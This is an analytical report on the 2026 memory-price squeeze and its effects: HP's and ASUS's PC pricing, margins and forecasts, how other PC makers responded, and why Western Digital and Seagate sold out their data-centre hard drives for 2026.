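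The same delay will apply when memory becomes cheaper. At the end of October 2026, HP held about 84 days of inventory, 11 days more than a quarter earlier. That figure covers the whole company, including printers. If chip prices fall, any PCs and memory in that stock will still carry 2026 costs.

### Less memory in each PC

A maker can avoid part of the increase by fitting less memory. Halving the amount offsets a doubling in price, but if the price triples, the maker's memory cost still rises by 50%. In the $1,000 example, memory and the SSD would then cost $157.50 instead of $315, and the parts cost would rise by 7.5%. With the same percentage margins, the laptop could sell for about $1,075, compared with $1,300 for the original specification.

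In November 2025, HP said it would redesign its PCs to use less memory and look for cheaper suppliers. By February it had halved the time it needed to qualify new parts, which let it change specifications faster. Patel also mentioned "decontenting", the industry's term for removing features to save money.

HP's OmniBook 5 14, announced in October 2026, starts at $699.99 with 8 GB of memory and a 256 GB SSD, according to Slashdot's *HP's Answer to the MacBook Neo Is Thinner, Lighter* (2026), which quotes The Verge. The base model still has an OLED screen, which is usually found on more expensive laptops. But 8 GB is half the memory Microsoft requires for a Copilot+ PC, so limiting memory to save money conflicts with HP's effort to sell more AI PCs.

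Su told Business Standard that most companies that had dropped their 8 GB models had brought them back. Dell said it would adjust its hardware to stay within customers' budgets, Asianet Newsable reported. James (2026), in *RAM prices are crazy high*, expected 8 GB laptops to remain on sale because of the shortage but advised readers not to buy one. A buyer comparing only prices may miss this kind of increase, because the laptop costs about the same but has less memory.

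### Fewer cheap models

Makers have the least room to absorb the extra cost on cheap laptops. Suppose a $500 laptop and a $1,500 laptop each contain $105 of memory and storage, and parts make up 70% of each price. Memory and storage are 30% of the parts cost for the cheap laptop and 10% for the expensive one. If their prices triple, each laptop costs $210 more to make, which raises the parts cost by 60% for the cheap laptop and 20% for the expensive one. Even if sellers pass on only the $210, the cheap laptop's price rises by 42%, and someone with $500 to spend may not buy it.

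A maker that cannot get enough memory also has a reason to save it for expensive models, which usually earn more profit per machine. Processor suppliers pushed makers towards expensive models too. Liao said Intel and AMD were directing their limited supply towards mid-range and high-end chips.

The Taiwanese maker MSI reportedly cut back about one-third of its line-up because it expected price rises to hit cheap PCs hardest. TrendForce attributes this to the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, but its summary doesn't make clear whether MSI cut a third of all its models or only a third of its entry-level range, which would be a much smaller change.

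When makers drop cheap models, the average price of a PC rises even if no model becomes more expensive. A rise in average selling price therefore overstates how much more a buyer pays for the same machine.

### Thinner margins

PC makers can also absorb some of the cost, but they have little profit to give up. HP's PC division had an operating margin of 5.8% in the quarter to October 2025, or $58 for every $1,000 of sales. That would cover just over a quarter of the extra $210 in the worked example. HP had some help from services and peripherals, which depend less on memory prices and brought in more than a third of the division's gross profit.

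In the quarter to October 2026, revenue at HP's PC division was 14% higher than a year earlier, although it shipped 29% fewer PCs. Revenue per PC was therefore about 60% higher, partly because business customers bought more expensive machines. But the division's operating margin had fallen to 3.0%, so it made about 17% less operating profit, in dollars, on each PC. This was partly because of memory and partly because HP had to spread its fixed costs over fewer machines.

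Competition limits how much of the memory cost a PC maker can pass on to buyers. Ehsan reported that HP wanted to try cheaper designs and suppliers before raising prices further, and that it planned more promotions after consumer demand weakened late in the quarter. TrendForce thought Lenovo, the biggest notebook maker, could use its scale to limit its price increases and possibly gain market share, according to I-Connect007's *Revises Down 2026 Global Notebook Shipments to a 5.4% YoY Decline*.

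## ASUS's price rises and those of other PC makers

ASUS was among the first PC makers to raise prices in 2026. By May, some of its models in Taiwan cost almost 30% more than in late 2025, a smaller increase than the head of its PC business had forecast in March. Its PC revenue kept growing, and its operating profit more than doubled, though AI servers account for a large part of that.

### What ASUS said, and when

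ASUS managers spoke about different markets and periods, and many of their best-known figures were forecasts. The table lists the main statements and the January price increase in Taiwanese shops.

| Date | Speaker | Market | Content | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | Samson Hu, joint chief executive | Worldwide | Price changes "where appropriate" | Warning |
| 30 December 2025 | Jose Liao, head of the systems business | Trade customers | Higher prices on some products from 5 January | Announcement |
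| 5 January 2026 | Taiwanese resellers | Taiwan | About 15–20% on notebooks | Actual rise |
| 23 March 2026 | Liao | Taiwan | 25–30% in the second quarter | Forecast |
| April 2026 | Arnold Su, ASUS India | India | Up to 45% by the third quarter, compared with December 2025 | Forecast |
| 23 June 2026 | Liao | Taiwan | Almost 30% since late 2025 on some models, with about 5% to come | Actual rise and forecast |
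| 26 August 2026 | Su | India | Increases in the third quarter, then 5–10% in the fourth | Actual rise and forecast |
| 27 October 2026 | ASUS | Commercial PCs | About 5% in each of the last two quarters of 2026, and at least 5% in early 2027 | Forecast |
| November 2026 | S.Y. Hsu, joint chief executive | Cheaper PCs | A possible return to 8 GB of memory | Plan under discussion |

On the November 2025 results call, an analyst asked whether ASUS would pass on the higher cost of memory and SSDs. ASUS (2025) replied that it had noticed DRAM supply tightening early in the year and had begun stocking more parts. At the end of September it had about two months of parts, plus nearly two months of finished products, including those with retailers. At a steady rate of sales, this stock would have lasted until about the end of January. HotHardware's *ASUS Issues PC Price Hike Warning Amid DRAM & NAND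 Shortage* attributes the comments on memory to Samson Hu, whom it calls Shubin Hu.

Hu underestimated how long memory prices would stay high. According to PC Gamer's *Acer and Asus will also pass on surging memory costs*, he thought they might become a little more reasonable during the first half of 2026, but DRAM contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter.

ASUS sent its letter to customers on 30 December, Webull reports. *ASUS HQ* (Saw, 2026) names Liao as the signatory. ASUS announced "strategic price adjustments for certain product combinations" from 5 January and blamed the cost of DRAM, NAND flash and SSDs. It later told the hardware site VideoCardz that the letter was private business correspondence, according to PC Gamer (2026), but it did not dispute the contents.

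Shops said ASUS had told resellers that ordinary notebooks would go up by NT$3,000–5,000 (about $95–160) and gaming laptops by NT$8,000–10,000, the Taiwanese paper Mirror Daily reported. TrendForce's *ASUS’s Reported 15-20% Price Hike Triggers Domino Effect* (2026) summarises the story and gives the overall increase as roughly 15–20%. Because ASUS set the increases in NT dollars rather than percentages, the prices of cheap machines could rise by a larger percentage. An extra NT$3,000 adds 21% to an entry-level notebook at NT$14,000, but only 10% to an office model at NT$30,000.

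On the same day, a retailer at Guanghua Digital Plaza, an electronics market in Taipei, also added about NT$6,000 to the prices of laptops from Acer, HP, Dell, MSI and Gigabyte. A price rise in a shop is therefore weak evidence that the manufacturer had raised its own prices. In the United States, PC Gamer found no large increases on ASUS laptops at the big online retailers in early January and thought many shops were still selling older stock.

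The calendar on the ASUS investor website lists an investor conference on 11 November 2025 and the next on 10 March 2026, so ASUS held none in February. The documented warnings of higher prices in the months around the January increase came in November, December and March.

By the March conference, ASUS had signed longer-term deals with memory suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *Asus warns PC shipments to fall*. The finance chief, Nick Wu, told investors that ASUS could cope with the cost of memory because it sold many expensive models, had good relations with its partners, and also made graphics cards and motherboards, according to PC Gamer's *Asus thinks 'high-end brand value and high-end product mix' will help it*. But in November ASUS expected fourth-quarter revenue from components such as these to be 15% lower than a year before.

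### Testing the March forecast

Liao told reporters at a laptop launch on 23 March that PC prices in Taiwan would rise by 25–30% from the first quarter to the second, according to *PC prices in Taiwan expected to rise 25-30% in Q2*, a Central News Agency report (Wu and Huang, 2026). ASUS planned to raise its own prices by at least that much. The report also cites a newspaper's finding that the leading brands had already raised retail prices by 10–15% in the first quarter.

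Together, these figures imply a total increase of 38–50% by the second quarter (1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375 and 1.15 × 1.30 = 1.495). In June, Liao put the increase since late 2025 at almost 30%. If prices rose 10–15% in the first quarter, they rose only about 13–18% in the second, roughly half of what Liao had forecast.

News reports differ on what the June figure covers. 中华网's *华硕：部分PC半年在台定价升三成，预估2026Q3仍有个位数涨幅* (2026) describes it as the price increase on some ASUS PCs in Taiwan between the fourth quarter of 2025 and May 2026. TechNews' *售後服務成筆電漲價新解方* (2026) applies it to the average price across Taiwan's notebook market. TrendForce's *ASUS Reportedly Sees Q3 PC Prices Rise by Around 5%* (2026) refers only to PC prices.

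If only some ASUS models had gone up by almost 30%, the average increase across its range was probably smaller and the forecast was even further off. A market average can overstate price increases because it also rises when shops sell fewer cheap laptops. The increase was below 38% by any of these measures.

Liao's March forecast was right if he meant that prices would be 25–30% higher than in late 2025. But Wu and Huang call the increase "sequential", the usual term for a comparison with the previous quarter, and report the first-quarter increase separately.

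Liao's forecast for the full year was closer. He expected ASUS's average selling price, which had risen by about 15% in the first quarter, to rise by 30% in 2026 as a whole. In June he said PC prices would be up by a total of about 30% by the second quarter and 35% by the third. If PC prices rose another 5% in the fourth quarter, and ASUS's average selling price moved in line with them, its average over the four quarters would be about 30% above the level of late 2025.

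In June, Liao said he expected only small price increases in the second half of the year, because memory, storage and processor prices had come down somewhat and buyers would not accept much higher prices. Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, said at about the same time that component prices were rising more slowly but not falling. Chen's account fits TrendForce's contract prices better, as those were still rising.

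The warnings also led many people in Taiwan to buy a PC in the first quarter to avoid paying more later, and sales over the first five months were slightly higher than a year before. Those customers were less likely to need a PC in the second half of the year, when sellers might have wanted to raise prices again.

### The forecast for India

Su's 45% was an upper limit. In Outlook Business' *ASUS Expects Laptop Prices Rising by as Much as 45% in 2026* (2026), he said that ASUS India had raised prices by about 10% in the first quarter and expected to raise them another 20–30% in the second. Those increases compound to 32–43%, so a small third-quarter increase could have brought the total to 45%.

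Su confirmed to Business Standard in August that prices had risen in the third quarter, but he did not give the total increase so far, which makes the forecast hard to check. Liao had expected a total increase of about 35% in Taiwan by then, but Indian prices may have moved differently.

In April, Su expected prices to stabilise by the end of the year. By August he was forecasting a further rise of 5–10% in the fourth quarter and did not expect prices to fall in 2027, though he said the outlook for that year was unclear.

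Su said the share of ASUS's Indian customers using interest-free instalment plans had grown from 20–25% in 2025 to almost 30% in the first quarter of 2026, and ASUS planned to offer them all year instead of mainly during sales. Laptops priced at ₹80,000 and above also grew from 30–35% of its Indian business to almost 40%. Su took this as a sign that customers wanted better machines, but some laptops may have passed ₹80,000 only because ASUS had raised their prices.

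### Smaller increases and less memory in late 2026

In October ASUS said it expected commercial PC prices to rise by about 5% in each of the last two quarters of 2026. 东方财富网's *华硕：预计2027上半年商用PC再涨5%* (2026) reports that the company expected a further rise of at least 5% in the first half of 2027 because parts were still scarce. If commercial PC prices had also risen 30% by the middle of 2026, two more 5% increases would make the total rise about 43% by the end of the year.

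The following month, ASUS discussed fitting less memory in its PCs. It had treated 16 GB as the standard even for cheaper models. While presenting the third-quarter results, co-CEO S.Y. Hsu said the company now had to reconsider this because of the cost of memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's Hungarian report *Visszatérhetnek a 8 GB RAM-os ASUS laptopok* (2026).

According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *ASUS може повернути 8 ГБ оперативної пам’яті у бюджетні та середні ПК* (2026), ASUS could pass higher costs on to buyers of premium PCs, while using 8 GB of memory would help it hold down the price of budget and mid-range models. Hsu did not say which models would change or when. Amir (2026) covered the remark in *Bad news, budget fans*. The headline says basic PCs will only offer 8 GB, but the summary says only that they "may" drop to that amount.

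Hsu said Microsoft had changed Windows 11 to run acceptably with 8 GB of memory, and that ASUS had worked with Microsoft on the specifications. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Microsoft's website in May still recommended 32 GB for the best experience, but Microsoft has since removed that advice.

### ASUS's sales and profits

ASUS's results cover AI servers, graphics cards and motherboards as well as PCs. The table shows its brand business results in billions of New Taiwan dollars. The figures for late 2025 come from ASUS and Futurum Group's *ASUSTeK Q4 FY 2025 Results Highlight Server Mix Shift*. For the first quarter of 2026, the revenue figure comes from DIGITIMES's *Asus's record revenue signals greater exposure to AI server demand* (2026) and the other figures come from Quartr's *ASUS (2357) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The figures in the last two rows come from Quartr's *ASUS (2357)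 Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) and *ASUS Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Gross margin | Operating profit | Operating margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 189.9 | 21% | 12.9% | 8.4 | 4.4% | 10.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 189.8 | 34% | 14.8% | 8.1 | 4.3% | 11.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 194.1 | 44% | 13.8% | 10.5 | 5.4% | 9.8 |
| Q2 2026 | 241 | 39% | 16.5% | 19.6 | 8.1% | 19.0 |
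| Q3 2026 | 258.8 | 36% | 15.9% | 22.0 | 8.5% | 21.6 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of the products sold. In the middle of 2026, ASUS's operating margin was well above its long-term target of 4–5%.

ASUS's systems group, which makes its PCs, brought in about NT$129 billion in the third quarter of 2026, half of the company's revenue. A year earlier it brought in about NT$101 billion, 53% of a smaller total. PC revenue therefore grew by nearly 30% and accounted for roughly two-fifths of the company's revenue growth. The comparison is approximate because ASUS reorganized its business groups in between.

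Server revenue grew faster over the year but less steadily. The infrastructure group, which sells servers, brought in about NT$87 billion in the second quarter of 2026, twice as much as a year before and 36% of ASUS's revenue. In the third quarter, its revenue fell to about NT$78 billion, or 30% of the total. ASUS had expected server revenue to rise by 10–15% between the two quarters, but some customers postponed their installations.

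ASUS's operating profit still rose by 12% in the third quarter, and PC revenue grew by about 19%, which suggests PCs were earning good profits despite much higher memory prices. But the quarterly totals do not separate PC profit from server profit, and servers had also become more profitable. Blanchard (2026), in *ASUS Q2 FY 2026 Earnings Hit Record Revenue on AI Servers*, attributes the servers' higher profitability to larger production volumes of systems built around Nvidia's GB300.

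In the first quarter, ASUS's net profit was 23% lower than a year before, although revenue had grown by 44%. According to Quartr, the gross margin fell because servers made up more of the sales, but Borecraft's *Asus posts record Q1 on AI server tailwind* (2026), a blog post, attributes the fall to the cost of memory in PCs and components. Both could have contributed.

Inventory bought at lower prices probably helped ASUS's margin recover in the second quarter, as it did for a time at HP. ASUS's inventory grew to NT$339.9 billion by the end of June, equal to 154 days of sales, because it was stockpiling expensive parts for the second half of the year. But by November, ASUS was warning that its operating profitability would come under pressure.

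ASUS's sales figures also suggest that the increase of almost 30% in Taiwan was not typical of its sales worldwide. In the second quarter of 2026, its PC revenue was 20% higher than a year before, and it shipped more Windows PCs, so its average revenue per PC must have risen by less than 20%, unless sales of other machines fell sharply. Prices may have risen later or by less in other countries, and ASUS was selling more commercial PCs, which changes the average.

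*Asus notebook shipments hold steady as commercial PCs offset gaming decline* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain estimates that ASUS's notebook shipments will be flat or fall by up to 1.3% in 2026. Commercial notebook shipments will grow by 27% and shipments of Chromebooks (cheap laptops that run Google's software) by 9%, offsetting declines in consumer and gaming models. Liao had expected PC shipments to grow by about 10% in the first half of the year. With notebook shipments almost unchanged over the full year, most of the increase in PC revenue must have come from higher prices and a more expensive mix of models.

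ASUS gave AI servers priority over PCs when it allocated memory and processors, Blanchard reports. Like the chipmakers, a PC maker with a large server business has to choose between supplying servers and PCs, and ASUS also favored servers.

### What other PC makers charged

Dell reportedly raised prices before ASUS did, by 10–30% across its range of commercial PCs from 17 December 2025, according to TrendForce's *ASUS to Raise Prices on Selected PC Lines from Jan. 5* (2025), which cites Business Insider. Differences in memory could explain much of that wide range, because the memory in a 64 GB workstation costs far more than the memory in a basic office laptop. In June 2026 the Chinese news site Lanjinger reported that Dell had raised server prices by 20–40% and would sharply raise PC prices again by July.

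Lenovo raised prices across its entire range on 5 January, the day ASUS's narrower increases took effect, according to Taiwanese press reports. In March it raised the retail prices of some models in China by more than 1,000 yuan (roughly $140), and in June Lanjinger's sources expected another increase across the range from July. Lenovo waited until after the June shopping festival, one of China's biggest annual sales events.

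LexisNexis (2026) reports that Enrique Lores of HP said in November 2025 that the company would raise PC prices. HP later sold far fewer PCs than a year before, and its 14% growth in PC revenue in the quarter to October 2026 came from earning more per PC. ASUS's PC revenue grew about twice as fast in the quarter to September, and the company expected to keep its shipments for the year roughly level.

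IDC had found that Lenovo, Dell, HP, Acer and ASUS were all warning customers of price increases of 15–20%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Making Your Next Laptop More Expensive*. That range was about right for the first round of increases in January but too low for the year as a whole, at least in Taiwan.

ASUS's increases had slowed, but Acer expected prices to keep rising. In September it forecast that PC prices would rise 5–20% in the fourth quarter, even though memory supply was improving, according to TweakTown's *Acer warns PC prices could rise by up to 20%* (2026). It thought average selling prices might peak in the middle of 2027.

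Small makers had to change their prices more often. Framework, an American maker of laptops that owners can repair and upgrade, raised the price of at least one system every month between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026). It also stopped selling memory modules on their own. Morales (2026) reports in *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* that the German laptop maker Schenker raised its prices in September, when DDR5 laptop modules cost six times as much as a year before.

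Apple was the main exception in the early months. It cut the price of the MacBook Air in Taiwan by NT$2,000 in November 2025, and American retailers discounted it by about $200. These cuts are limited evidence of lower costs, since shops often discount laptops in November and the steepest memory price increases came later. But in February 2026, Ars Technica still counted Apple among the companies that had limited their price increases. By November, Apple was warning that memory shortages and prices had not yet peaked, according to InternetUA.

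### How size and supply contracts made a difference

Even Lenovo, the largest PC maker, had to raise the price of everything it sold. But a large company can prepare for an increase. Lenovo had begun stockpiling memory by November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025), and ASUS had about four months of parts and finished products before its first price increase.

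This helps to explain why the big brands raised prices every few months while Framework raised them monthly. A company with plenty of stock and quarterly contracts knows most of its costs for the coming weeks. Framework's monthly increases suggest that it was buying memory at close to current prices and had little older stock to sell first. Small companies may also have paid more. Schenker reported a sixfold increase, while DRAM contract prices had risen a little over fivefold by the third quarter, although Schenker's figure is for finished laptop modules and the contract figure is for chips.

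Long-term supply agreements protect some buyers more than others. Apple had contracts with its NAND suppliers and all three big DRAM makers, and Mirror Daily credited these with keeping its supply and prices more stable than those of Windows PC brands. HP's agreements secured its supply, but its PC margin still fell. ASUS raised its prices again in the second quarter after signing longer-term deals.

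Analysts told LexisNexis that Apple's scale and pricing power also put it in a better position than most device makers. A company that earns more on each computer can absorb higher memory costs for a while without losing money. Framework doesn't earn enough per computer to do this, and even HP's PC division has thin margins.

With margins that thin, a price quoted too early can wipe out the profit on an order. The $1,000 laptop in the earlier example contains $105 of memory and storage. If those parts double in cost after a maker agrees to sell the laptop for $1,000 but before it builds it, the maker spends an extra $105, which is more than the $58 it would have earned at HP's operating margin of late 2025. Lenovo told customers that all its outstanding quotes would expire on 1 January 2026. Liao said in March that, for the same reason, ASUS was concentrating on orders for delivery within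 a quarter.

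## Why Western Digital and Seagate had already sold their 2026 hard drives

The largest buyers of hard drives were ordering a year or more ahead. By late January 2026, when Western Digital and Seagate reported their results for the last quarter of 2025, data-centre customers had reserved almost all the high-capacity drives the two companies expected to make in 2026. Both companies planned to meet the demand by making drives that hold more data rather than by making more drives.

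### What the two companies told investors

heise based its report on what the two chief executives told analysts, and its quotations are close to the transcripts. It quotes Seagate's Dave Mosley as saying that nearline capacity was "fully allocated" through 2026 and that Seagate would begin taking orders for the first half of 2027 within months. The transcript of Seagate's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) has the same words.

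The Western Digital quotation combines two separate remarks without changing their meaning. In the opening statement, transcribed in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Western Digital Corp Earnings Call*, chief executive Irving Tan (heise uses the name Tiang Yew Tan) said the company had firm purchase orders from its seven largest customers through 2026. He said "pretty much sold out" later, in reply to an analyst, according to donlineuk's blog post *Western Digital is already sold out of hard drives for all of 2026* (2026), which quotes the reply.

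But the reply was less clear about later years. Tan mentioned agreements with "two of them" for 2027 and "one of them" for 2028, which could mean only two customers, one of them signed for both years. GMT8 Press' *Western Digital Corporation (WDC.US)Second Quarter of Fiscal Year 2026 Conference Call* counts two customers for 2027 and another for 2028. The opening statement supports that count, since it said three of the five largest customers had agreements, two lasting through 2027 and one through 2028. Western Digital therefore had three big customers under agreement for 2027 but only one for 2028.

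heise also wrote that nearline drives made up 87% of Seagate's hard drive sales, which sounds like a share of revenue. It is a share of capacity. Seagate shipped 190 exabytes in the quarter, and 165 of them went to data centres. Those drives brought in 79% of its revenue. The other 21% came from consumer drives, video surveillance and similar markets, which Mosley's statement did not cover.

Tan did not limit his statement to nearline drives, but cloud customers accounted for 89% of Western Digital's revenue. "Sold out" did not mean that shops had no hard drives, since the company still sold $168 million worth of consumer drives in the quarter.

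heise thought Toshiba was probably in a similar position. It had no statement from Toshiba to go on, because the company left the stock exchange in 2023 and publishes little about its finances.

### Purchase orders and long-term agreements

Most of the drives that the companies had sold in January did not exist yet. Drive makers use wafers to make the tiny heads that read and write data, much as chipmakers use them to make chips, and the process takes a long time. Mosley said Seagate starts wafers based on what it must deliver six to nine months later. Seagate therefore wants firm orders well in advance, and customers who need drives for a new data centre want to be sure of getting them.

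In October 2025, three months before the January announcement, Seagate told analysts that customers had committed to most of its high-capacity production through 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Seagate Technology Holdings PLC Earnings Call*.

A purchase order, the firmer of the two kinds of contract, commits a customer to buy a set quantity at a set price. Seagate had purchase orders for every quarter of 2026, so it knew the volume and price of nearly everything it would ship to data centres.

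Long-term agreements extend further ahead and leave more terms open. For 2027, Seagate and its customers had agreed on volumes but not on prices. Western Digital's agreements covered both, according to Futurum Group's *Western Digital Q2 FY 2026 Results Beat on Cloud HDD Demand*. Tan later explained that the company could still adjust the prices when it introduced drives with higher capacities or new features, according to Barchart's *the 5 most interesting analyst questions from western digitals q1 earnings call*.

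Under Western Digital's agreements, customers reserve storage in exabytes rather than a number of drives. Suppose a cloud company reserves 100 exabytes for 2027. Western Digital could supply this with about 3.1 million 32-terabyte drives or 2.5 million 40-terabyte drives. If the customer moves to the larger model, Western Digital has about 600,000 drives left to sell to someone else.

In January, Seagate expected to have only a little output left for the open market. Mosley said it might ship a few more drives than planned if customers finished testing new models early. Customers had reserved this extra output too by the time of Seagate's October earnings call, according to the Chinese report *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026). Long-term agreements then covered the vast majority of Seagate's nearline capacity through 2028, and a few cloud customers had signed agreements that ran to 2030.

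Western Digital had committed less of its output than Seagate. Its finance chief, Kris Sennesael, said in October that some of its capacity was not under contract and was selling at very strong prices, according to a transcript published by Forecaster. Tan said on the same call that Western Digital had a good idea of what its seven largest customers would need until 2030 or 2031. This is a weaker statement than Seagate's, because customers can share their plans without committing to buy.

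### Why AI companies buy hard drives at all

The drives sold out mainly because they are much cheaper than SSDs. *存储硬盘三巨头之一，宣布大举扩产* (中新经纬, 2026), a Chinese news report from October, puts the price of an SSD at about 20 times that of a hard drive, presumably of equal capacity. *Toshiba is chasing a bigger slice of the AI storage boom* (Udinmwen, 2026) also attributes AI companies' choice of hard drives, the slower technology, to the price gap.

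The drive makers don't publish what cloud companies pay, but their results allow a rough estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, Western Digital's revenue was $4.4 billion on 248 exabytes, or about $18 per terabyte. Seagate's was about $19 per terabyte, which slightly overstates its drive prices because some of its revenue comes from other products. At 20 times these prices, SSDs would cost roughly $355–385 per terabyte. One exabyte of storage would therefore cost less than $20 million with hard drives and more than $350 million with SSDs.

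The price gap between SSDs and hard drives had grown quickly. By TrendForce's forecasts, NAND contract prices roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while the two drive makers' revenue per terabyte rose by less than 30%. If SSD prices rose as fast as flash prices, an SSD would have cost only about eight times as much per terabyte as a hard drive at the end of 2025.

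AI companies have plenty of data that doesn't need an SSD. Mosley's examples included the copies of a model that developers save during training and the past records that AI agents consult. Tan also mentioned the logs and outputs that AI systems produce as they run. Mosley said people were also uploading 20 million videos a day to YouTube, up from 2 million three years earlier.

中新经纬 cites an IDC forecast that the world will generate 718 zettabytes of data in 2030 (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes), and that hard drives will store about 60% of it. The 60% makes sense only as a share of the data that people keep, which is a small part of what they generate. Storing 60% of all the data generated would take about 430 zettabytes, but the industry expected to ship only about two zettabytes of hard drives in 2026.

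### Bigger drives instead of more drives

A drive maker can increase its output by making more drives or by fitting more data on each one. Mosley told analysts in January that Seagate would only fit more data on each drive. Western Digital had taken the same position in October, when Sennesael said the company would not spend money on making more units.

To fit more data on a disc, engineers have to shrink the magnetic grains that store it. Very small grains can lose their magnetisation at normal temperatures unless the disc's coating is harder to magnetise. An ordinary write head is too weak to record on such a coating, so heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) adds a laser to the head. According to Pulse 2.0's *Seagate Reports $1.29 Billion Q4 Profit And $3.18 Billion Fiscal 2026 Profit*, the drive briefly heats a small spot on the disc while it writes. The heat makes the spot easier to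 magnetise, and the data becomes stable as the spot cools.

Seagate already sells HAMR drives under the name Mozaic, and shipped more than 1.5 million of them in the last quarter of 2025. Western Digital was still selling drives based on ePMR, an improved form of conventional recording that uses an electric current to help the head write. Its largest model held 26 terabytes with ordinary tracks, or 32 terabytes with partly overlapping tracks.

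The table shows the largest nearline drives each company was shipping and what it planned next.

| | Late 2025 | Late 2026 | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | HAMR, 3 TB per disc | HAMR, 44 TB per drive | 5 TB and then 6 TB per disc; 10 TB per disc early in the 2030s |
| Western Digital | ePMR, up to 32 TB per drive | ePMR, up to 40 TB per drive | HAMR, 44 TB per drive, in the first half of 2027; customer tests of 55 TB drives in the second half |

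Seagate puts ten discs in each drive and says it will keep that number to avoid extra cost and complexity. Western Digital's planned 55-terabyte model has eleven discs of five terabytes each.

In late 2025, Seagate shipped 26% more capacity than a year earlier with roughly the same number of drives. The average capacity of its nearline drives rose 22% to nearly 23 terabytes, so the 165 exabytes it shipped to data centres amounted to about 7.2 million drives.

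Suppose Seagate keeps making 7.2 million nearline drives a quarter and wants to ship 25% more capacity a year later, about the rate both companies aim for. The average drive then has to hold about 29 terabytes. If Seagate replaces 23-terabyte drives with 40-terabyte ones, it has to switch about a third of its production, or 2.4 million drives a quarter:

- 4.8 million drives × 23 TB = 110 exabytes
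- 2.4 million drives × 40 TB = 96 exabytes
- total = 206 exabytes, compared with 166 before

Each further year of 25% growth is harder to achieve. The average drive would have to hold 36 terabytes after the second year and 45 after the third, which is more than the largest drive Seagate was shipping in late 2026. Growth slows if a new generation of drives is late.

New drives also take time to reach customers. Each cloud company tests a new model before buying it in quantity, and Western Digital expected its first two hyperscale customers to finish testing its HAMR drives in early 2027. Seagate's Mosley warned in January that production of the four-terabyte discs would grow more slowly than in some earlier product changes, because the factories were full of older models that customers had already ordered.

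Western Digital shipped 22% more capacity in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while Tan said demand was growing by 25% a year. Compton (2026), in *Western Digital Earnings*, attributed the company's record profit to higher prices and noted that volume growth had slowed. Tan expected growth to speed up as the new models arrived, but said the gap between supply and demand would not close soon.

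### Could they have built more drives as well?

Both companies had reason to concentrate on bigger drives. Seagate's finance chief, Gianluca Romano, said a drive costs about the same to make whether it holds 30 or 40 terabytes, so each terabyte becomes cheaper. With bigger drives, customers also need fewer racks and less electricity to store the same amount of data.

That does not explain why they ruled out doing both. Mosley recalled that two years earlier Seagate had much lower revenue and a poor balance between supply and demand. An expanded factory would be a burden if that happened again. But Seagate also calls its policy "supply discipline", and scarce drives support high prices.

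Both companies had the money to expand production. Western Digital generated $1.4 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 and returned $1.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Seagate planned to pay out 75% of its free cash flow from early 2027. Western Digital did expect to invest slightly more than its usual 4–6% of revenue over the next two years, but in recording technology and factory automation.

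Toshiba, by contrast, plans to expand. Evertiq's *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026), citing Nikkei, reported in October 2026 that the company would spend about ¥60 billion (about $380 million) on its plant in the Philippines. The investment is meant to double Toshiba's capacity for data-centre drives from its 2025 level within its 2027 fiscal year. It amounts to slightly more than 25% of the free cash flow that Western Digital generated in one quarter.

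Toshiba wants to raise its market share from just over 10% to 30%. 快科技's *第三大HDD硬盘厂商东芝宣布扩产* (2026) puts the 2025 shares at 47% for Seagate, 42% for Western Digital and 11% for Toshiba. It may have swapped the first two, since Western Digital was shipping about 13% more capacity than Seagate at the end of that year. Consumer drives also make up a larger proportion of Toshiba's sales than of its two rivals' sales. Its average drive held less than nine terabytes in 2025, compared with 14 for theirs.

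Toshiba's expansion will help, but the company supplied only about 11 of every 100 exabytes that drive makers shipped in 2025. Doubling its output would add another 11. Western Digital and Seagate would together add 22 if they grew by 25% in a single year.

Both rivals played down the plan. Tan suggested that a company unable to make its own heads and discs may have to build more drives just to keep its market share. Mosley said that adding meaningful capacity takes heavy investment in research and technology, and is far harder than plugging in a few machines. Both have an interest in persuading investors that Toshiba won't push prices down, though Toshiba does have to catch up on capacity per drive.

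### Prices and margins during 2026

heise took Western Digital's higher gross margin in late 2025, 46.1% compared with 38.4% a year earlier, as a sign that the company was charging more. The results give this only limited support. Revenue had grown by 25% and capacity shipped by 22%, so Western Digital earned only about 2% more per terabyte. Seagate earned about 3% less. The margins rose mainly because bigger drives had made each terabyte cheaper to produce.

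Prices rose much faster later in the year. The table shows both companies' revenue and gross margins, which leave out some items, such as the cost of paying staff in shares. The spring and summer figures come from Western Digital (2026), Seagate (2026) and Pulse 2.0. Seagate's latest figures come from 鲍 (2026), *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高*. A dash means a figure is missing from these sources.

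| Quarter | Western Digital revenue | Western Digital gross margin | Seagate revenue | Seagate gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $3.0bn | 46.1% | $2.83bn | 42.2% |
| Q1 2026 | – | over 50% | $3.11bn | 47.0% |
| Q2 2026 | $3.75bn | 54.4% | about $3.6bn | – |
| Q3 2026 | $4.4bn | 58.1% | $4.23bn | 57.8% |
| Q4 2026, company forecast | $5.0–5.2bn | 60–61% | $4.7–4.9bn | – |

In the third quarter of 2026, Western Digital's average price per terabyte was 28% higher than a year earlier. This increase and the 22% rise in capacity account for its 55% revenue growth. Seagate's revenue grew by 61%, while its production costs grew by only 13%.

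By the third quarter, Seagate's revenue per terabyte had risen by about 29%, from $15 to $19. This was much more than Mosley had predicted in January, when he said the price per terabyte in future agreements could stay flat or rise slightly.

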